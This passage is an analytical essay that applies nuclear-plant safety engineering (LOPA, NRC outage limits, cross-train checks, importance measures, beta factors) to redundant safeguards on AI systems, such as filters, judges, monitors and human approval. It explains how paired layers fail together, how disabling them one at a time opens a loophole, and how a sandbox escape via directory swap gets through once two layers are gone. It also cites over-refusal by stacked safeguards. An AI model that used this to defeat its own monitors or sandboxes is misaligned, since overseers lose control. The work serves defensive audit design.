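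- **Independence:** the layer doesn't rely on the other layers or on whatever caused the hazard.
- **Specificity:** it is designed to prevent the accident in question.
- **Dependability:** it works as often as the analysis assumes.
- **Auditability:** someone can check that it works.

According to Primatech, a consultancy, a safeguard can qualify for one hazard but not for another, and analysts often get this wrong. Similarly, a filter in a safety chart may be a sound backup against one class of attack and useless against another.

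Now suppose both layers take their readings from the same sensor. If the analyst credits only the better layer, the estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year, ten times the first figure.

The true frequency probably lies between the two estimates. If the shared sensor causes half of the better layer's failures, the sensor fails 1 time in 200. If the layers' other parts fail independently, both layers fail together about 0.55 per cent of the time, which gives 0.00055 accidents a year. Treating the layers as fully independent therefore understates the accident frequency by a factor of 5.5, and ignoring the weaker layer overstates it by a factor of 1.8.

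Fearnley, of Jacobs Consultancy, warns that many early LOPA studies gave safeguards credit that would not be accepted today. Strict rules can lead to the opposite error, making a plant appear to need expensive new protection that would bring little benefit.

In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) of an AI system, an analyst who looks only for shared equipment might count two AI judges as independent layers, although Yang found that such judges tend to miss the same attacks. An auditor therefore also needs to measure how often both judges miss the same attack.

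### Limits on losing two trains at once

In nuclear engineering, a train is a set of equipment that can perform a safety function by itself, and many safety systems have two. A plant's licence includes technical specifications that limit how long equipment may be out of service. The table shows limits from the 2012 edition of the NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a template for the specifications of one family of reactors. The first two rows come from an example that explains how the rules work.

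| Out of service | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| One pump | 7 days |
| A second pump at the same time | None: the general shutdown rule applies |
| Snubbers (pipe restraints) serving one train | 72 hours |
| Snubbers serving more than one train | 12 hours |
| Two or more power distribution subsystems, with a safety function lost | None: the general shutdown rule applies |

A plant with one of its two pumps out of service has seven days to restore it. If it misses that deadline, it has 6 hours to reach hot standby and 36 hours to reach cold shutdown. If both pumps are out, the plant must begin shutting down even if neither has been out for seven days.

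Another example in the specifications shows a loophole in setting separate time limits for each outage. A plant may run without one train of system X for 7 days, or without one train of system Y for 72 hours. If each train kept failing before the other was repaired, the plant could run indefinitely without ever having everything in service. The NRC therefore requires a limit on the total time spent in any combination of such outages. An AI developer could create the same loophole by switching off a filter one week and a monitor the next, each within its own limit.

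Under the rule on barriers, a plant may run for up to 30 days with a barrier out of service if at least one train still has working protection. It may apply this allowance to two trains at once if the missing barriers guard against different kinds of event. By the same logic, an AI operator could safely switch off two layers together if they protect against different classes of attack and each class still has a working defence.

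The 2021 edition of the NRC's *Westinghouse STS* makes an exception for testing during certain refuelling work. Operators may take one of two cooling loops out of service for up to two hours, but only if the other loop is working and running.

### Checking the other train

Sometimes the two outages are in different systems. Suppose each train has a pump and a supply of cooling water. Train A's cooling water fails, so pump A can't run. Pump B is already out for repair. The maintenance list shows one failed water supply and one failed pump, but the plant has lost both trains.

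The standard specifications therefore require a cross-train check. TSTF's *SFDP Clarifications* (1999), an industry proposal to amend the rules, reproduces the requirement. When a support system fails, the operator identifies the equipment that depends on it, including equipment further down the chain. A safety function may be lost if any of these is also out of service:

- equipment that could replace the directly affected equipment
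- equipment that could replace something further down the chain
- a support system that the replacement equipment needs

The check covers existing failures, not possible further ones. TSTF explains that the time limits already account for running temporarily without a backup. A plant may therefore operate without redundancy for a limited time, but it must act immediately if it loses the function itself.

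For AI layers, the equivalent is to check dependencies before switching anything off. If classifier A and human approval step B back each other up, and B relies on a notification service, then disabling A while that service is down leaves neither layer working. This risk would not be visible in the settings of either A or B.

### Assessing combined outages

Time limits can't cover every combination of failures, so US nuclear plants must also assess combinations before maintenance. In a paper recommending a rule change, the NRC (1997) reported that inspectors had found many cases in which plants took equipment out of service for preventive maintenance without assessing safety. Some of these cases had significantly increased risk.

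At the time, the rule said only that plants "should" make these assessments. The NRC (1998) planned to change this to "shall" and extend the duty to all planned maintenance. The resulting proposal, NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1998), called for plants to assess the cumulative effect of everything out of service. The final rule followed in July 1999 as paragraph (a)(4) of 10 CFR 50.65, which requires plants to "assess and manage the increase in risk" before maintenance (quoted in NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*).

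The duty still applies. NRC's *IMC 0609 Appendix K* (2026) describes how inspectors should rate a plant's failure to meet it, and *10 CFR 53.715* (2026) repeats the duty in a new set of reactor rules.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015) leaves room for judgement. Plants set thresholds for action and base their precautions on how much the risk rises and for how long. The rule doesn't ban risky combinations outright, but someone has to consider them before the work starts.

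### Importance measures and their blind spot

To decide which parts deserve the most attention, nuclear engineers use a risk model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. Two common measures summarise a part's importance:

Risk achievement worth = risk with the part failed ÷ present risk

Fussell-Vesely importance = the share of present risk from accidents that involve the part failing

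Risk achievement worth is close to a single-removal test, except that every other part keeps its normal chance of failing. Fussell-Vesely importance depends on how often the part currently contributes to accidents, so a reliable part with a reliable backup scores low.

Suppose an emergency that needs either train A or train B arises 300 times in a million years of operation. Each train is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, so both are unavailable in an emergency, and the core is damaged, an average of 0.03 times per million years. Other causes damage the core 9.97 times per million years, for a total of 10.

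| State of the plant | Core damage per million years | Compared with present risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 1 |
| Train A failed | 12.97 | 1.3 times |
| Train B failed | 12.97 | 1.3 times |
| Both failed | 309.97 | 31 times |

Each train has a risk achievement worth of 1.3 and a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.003. These scores look low, but losing both trains increases the risk 31 times.

This matters under 10 CFR 50.69, which lets US plants relax special requirements for equipment of low safety significance. The industry guideline for that rule normally counts a part as significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 or its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. Neither train in the example reaches either threshold.

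To compensate, the guideline also scores common-cause events, in which one cause disables several similar parts, and counts them as significant if their risk achievement worth exceeds 20. An event that disabled both trains would score 31. Plants must also review defence in depth separately and test what happens if all the low-significance parts become less reliable together, typically by a factor of three to five.

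In the example, making one train fail five times as often adds 0.12 accidents per million years, and making both do so adds 0.72, three times the sum of the separate effects. Operators who assessed the effect of relaxing maintenance on each train separately, then relaxed it on both, would miss most of the increase.

Risk models usually include common-cause events only for similar equipment. If two quite different layers back each other up, such as a text filter and a human reviewer, the model may not include the loss of both. The joint reliability test and the review of defence in depth would then have to reveal the overlap.

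### Shared outages and the beta factor

The beta factor, β, is the share of a layer's outages that also disable its partner. If each layer is unavailable a fraction q of the time, then

P(both unavailable) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term covers shared outages, and the second covers separate outages that happen to coincide. If q is 2 per cent and no outages are shared, both layers are down 0.04 per cent of the time, or 3.5 hours a year. If 10 per cent of outages are shared, this rises to 0.2 + 0.032 = 0.23 per cent, or about 20 hours a year.

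Most of those 20 hours come from the shared outages, so making the layers more reliable helps less than it would if they failed independently. Halving q would cut the joint outage by about half instead of three quarters. Adding a third layer exposed to the same shared cause would reduce it only from 0.23 to 0.20 per cent. Giving the layers separate servers, credentials and administrators could help more, if sharing these causes the shared outages.

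For two layers with equal outage rates, a β of 10 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 in the earlier formula for joint misses. That formula covers attacks that both layers miss while working, and β covers times when neither is working. An operator needs both figures because an attack can get through either way.

Neither figure accounts for an attacker who disables the layers, or for staff who switch off several at once. Staff did this in some of the 2026 testing incidents. A rule limiting who can disable both layers addresses that risk.

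### What to look for in AI audit rules

Several documents address how developers or outsiders should judge the protections on AI systems. They include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the audit provisions of Illinois's SB 315, the UK AI Security Institute's guidance on evaluating safeguards, and OpenAI's September 2026 post on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). Four questions determine whether a document of this kind would protect a redundant pair:

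1. Must the developer identify which layers stop each serious attack class?
2. Must it test each layer with its backups switched off, and test the system with all of them off?
3. Must it prevent people from disabling all of those layers at once without special approval?
4. Must it restrict or stop the AI system if all of them fail?

A general duty to maintain effective safeguards doesn't settle any of these questions. A developer could satisfy it by showing that the complete system stops an attack, even if one of two backups had been broken for months. Red-teaming, in which testers attack the complete system, has the same limitation. It is essential for finding attacks that every layer misses, but when an attack is blocked, it doesn't show how many layers would have stopped it.

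An audit that tests safeguards one at a time isn't enough, because it can't show that at least one safeguard in a redundant pair must stay.

### Why approve the pair

Suppose one team asks to disable ZTAC's ban on process creation and another asks to disable the descriptor walk. A reviewer who checks each request against the latest single-removal tests would approve both, and the directory swap would get through.

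If one approval covers both layers, a reviewer who receives separate requests to remove each layer can see that they affect the same protection and can grant only one. The approval should name the attack class, the layers that stop it and the results for each layer alone. It should also limit how long the system may run with one layer and state what must stop if both are lost. For a coding agent, this might be access to sensitive files.

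The main alternative is to approve layers individually but rerun every removal test on the current system before each change. Once the ban is gone, a new test would show that removing the walk lets the attack through, and the reviewer would refuse the second request. This works well for permanent changes made one after another, but it doesn't help when two teams make changes at the same time, or when one layer fails unexpectedly while the other is down for maintenance.

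Assessing changes one at a time also depends on people updating the baseline. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) proposed letting plants use calculated risk to show that a change causes no "more than minimal increase" in accidents or malfunctions. When two pieces of equipment are redundant, removing the first may pass such a test easily. Removing the second should fail, but only if the calculation accounts for the first removal. An AI developer who assessed each removal against last year's system, which still had both defences, could approve both.

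A company can still use Shapley values to divide its budget, but not to decide whether a team may remove a layer.

### A broken layer behind a working one

Treating two defences as one unit can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose defences A and B should each stop an attack. The table shows the results if one or both have failed unnoticed.

| Condition | Both on | A off | B off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
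| Both work | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeds |
| A is broken | Stopped | Stopped | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B is broken | Stopped | Succeeds | Stopped | Succeeds |
| Both are broken | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

An auditor who tests only with both layers on and with both off can't tell whether both layers work, only A works, or only B works. Testing each layer with the other off distinguishes these cases. Removing one layer at a time, which seemed useless for measuring the layers' value, is therefore the right way to check that each backup works.

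These tests also have to be frequent. Suppose a layer breaks without warning about once every 100 weeks, and the operator repairs it only after a test finds the fault. The layer is then broken about 2 per cent of the time if it is tested every four weeks, and about 22 per cent if it is tested once a year.

A nuclear plant keeps the second cooling loop running while testing the first. The operator of an AI system can usually run the tests on an isolated copy and leave the live defences on. The copy needs the same settings as the live system, or the tests could miss a fault that the copy doesn't have.

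### Numbers, owners and larger groups

Regulators may worry about the number of pairs, since 20 layers make 190 of them. Most pairs need no special rule, because the two layers protect against different attacks or a third layer also stops whatever both would stop. The developer can find many of the important overlaps by recording which layers would stop each serious attack, then confirm them with removal tests.

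Daily operation is easier still, because when one of the 20 layers fails, staff need to check only its listed partners, at most 19 of them. At nuclear plants, a failure can trigger a similar cross-train check.

Joint approval could also blur responsibility, because each team may assume that the other is looking after the pair. The solution is to keep one owner for each layer, who maintains and tests it, and to appoint one person to approve changes to the pair. That person should be able to refuse a change that both owners want.

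If three layers would each stop the same attack, a ban on removing any two would be too strict. The approval should cover all three together, because the attack succeeds only if all of them fail (they form the minimal cut set). Approval can be routine while at least two layers work, time-limited when one is left, and suspended when none is.

Because layers can fail together, the approval also needs evidence about shared outages and joint misses, not just a list of names.

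### The cost of keeping backups

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) raises several objections to adding layers of defence. The layers may rely on the same power supply. They also make a system more complicated, which creates opportunities for mistakes and new routes for attackers. A capable attacker may get past any number of weak defences, so one strong layer could be a better use of the same money.

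In a reply to the post, the commenter zeshen argued that safety engineers use several barriers because even a good one can fail. OscarD answered that limited resources still force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both points are right, and the case for a backup depends on how reliable the first layer is and what else the developer could do with the same resources.

Extra layers can also block legitimate work. With all seven safeguards in place, Alotaibi and Ahmed's system refused most of the harmless prompts in their test. A rule that made every layer permanent could therefore leave users with a system that is safe but barely usable. The rule might also discourage developers from trying new safeguards if they feared they could never remove them.

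Pair-level approval requires the developer to know what the remaining layers can do before removing one, but it doesn't require anyone to add a layer or keep one forever. Testing the remaining layers costs money, so regulators should begin with attack classes that could cause severe harm and let developers use simpler checks for the rest.

### When removing a redundant layer is justified

An operator can remove a layer that adds nothing in any combination, meaning that it stops no relevant attacks with its partners off and doesn't help another layer work. A layer that always fails at the same time as its partner and misses the same attacks is almost as easy to give up.

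Deciding whether to remove a layer that has a working backup requires comparing costs. Suppose 50 attacks of one class arrive each year at random times. Either of two layers stops all of them when it is working, but each is down 2 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of outages are shared. On average, about 0.12 attacks a year succeed with both layers and 1 succeeds with only one, so removing a layer lets through about 0.88 more a year.

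If removing the layer saves $100,000 a year, the saving covers the added risk as long as a successful attack costs less than about $113,000. Removal might be sensible if the layer protects a password that staff can quickly replace, but not if an attack could kill people.

The estimate is far too low if attackers can tell when the remaining layer is down or find a way past it. The operator should test that layer alone against attackers who adapt to it. If the result is unacceptable, the operator can use the savings to improve the remaining layer or choose a cheaper backup before removing the old layer.

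Commey's ten trials of the descriptor walk without the ban on process creation are too few to justify dropping the ban. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the directory swap succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time would take 299 trials without a success. Someone would also have to test swaps during writing.

If later tests support removal, the operator should change the approval at the same time so that staff suspend the affected file access whenever the walk is down.
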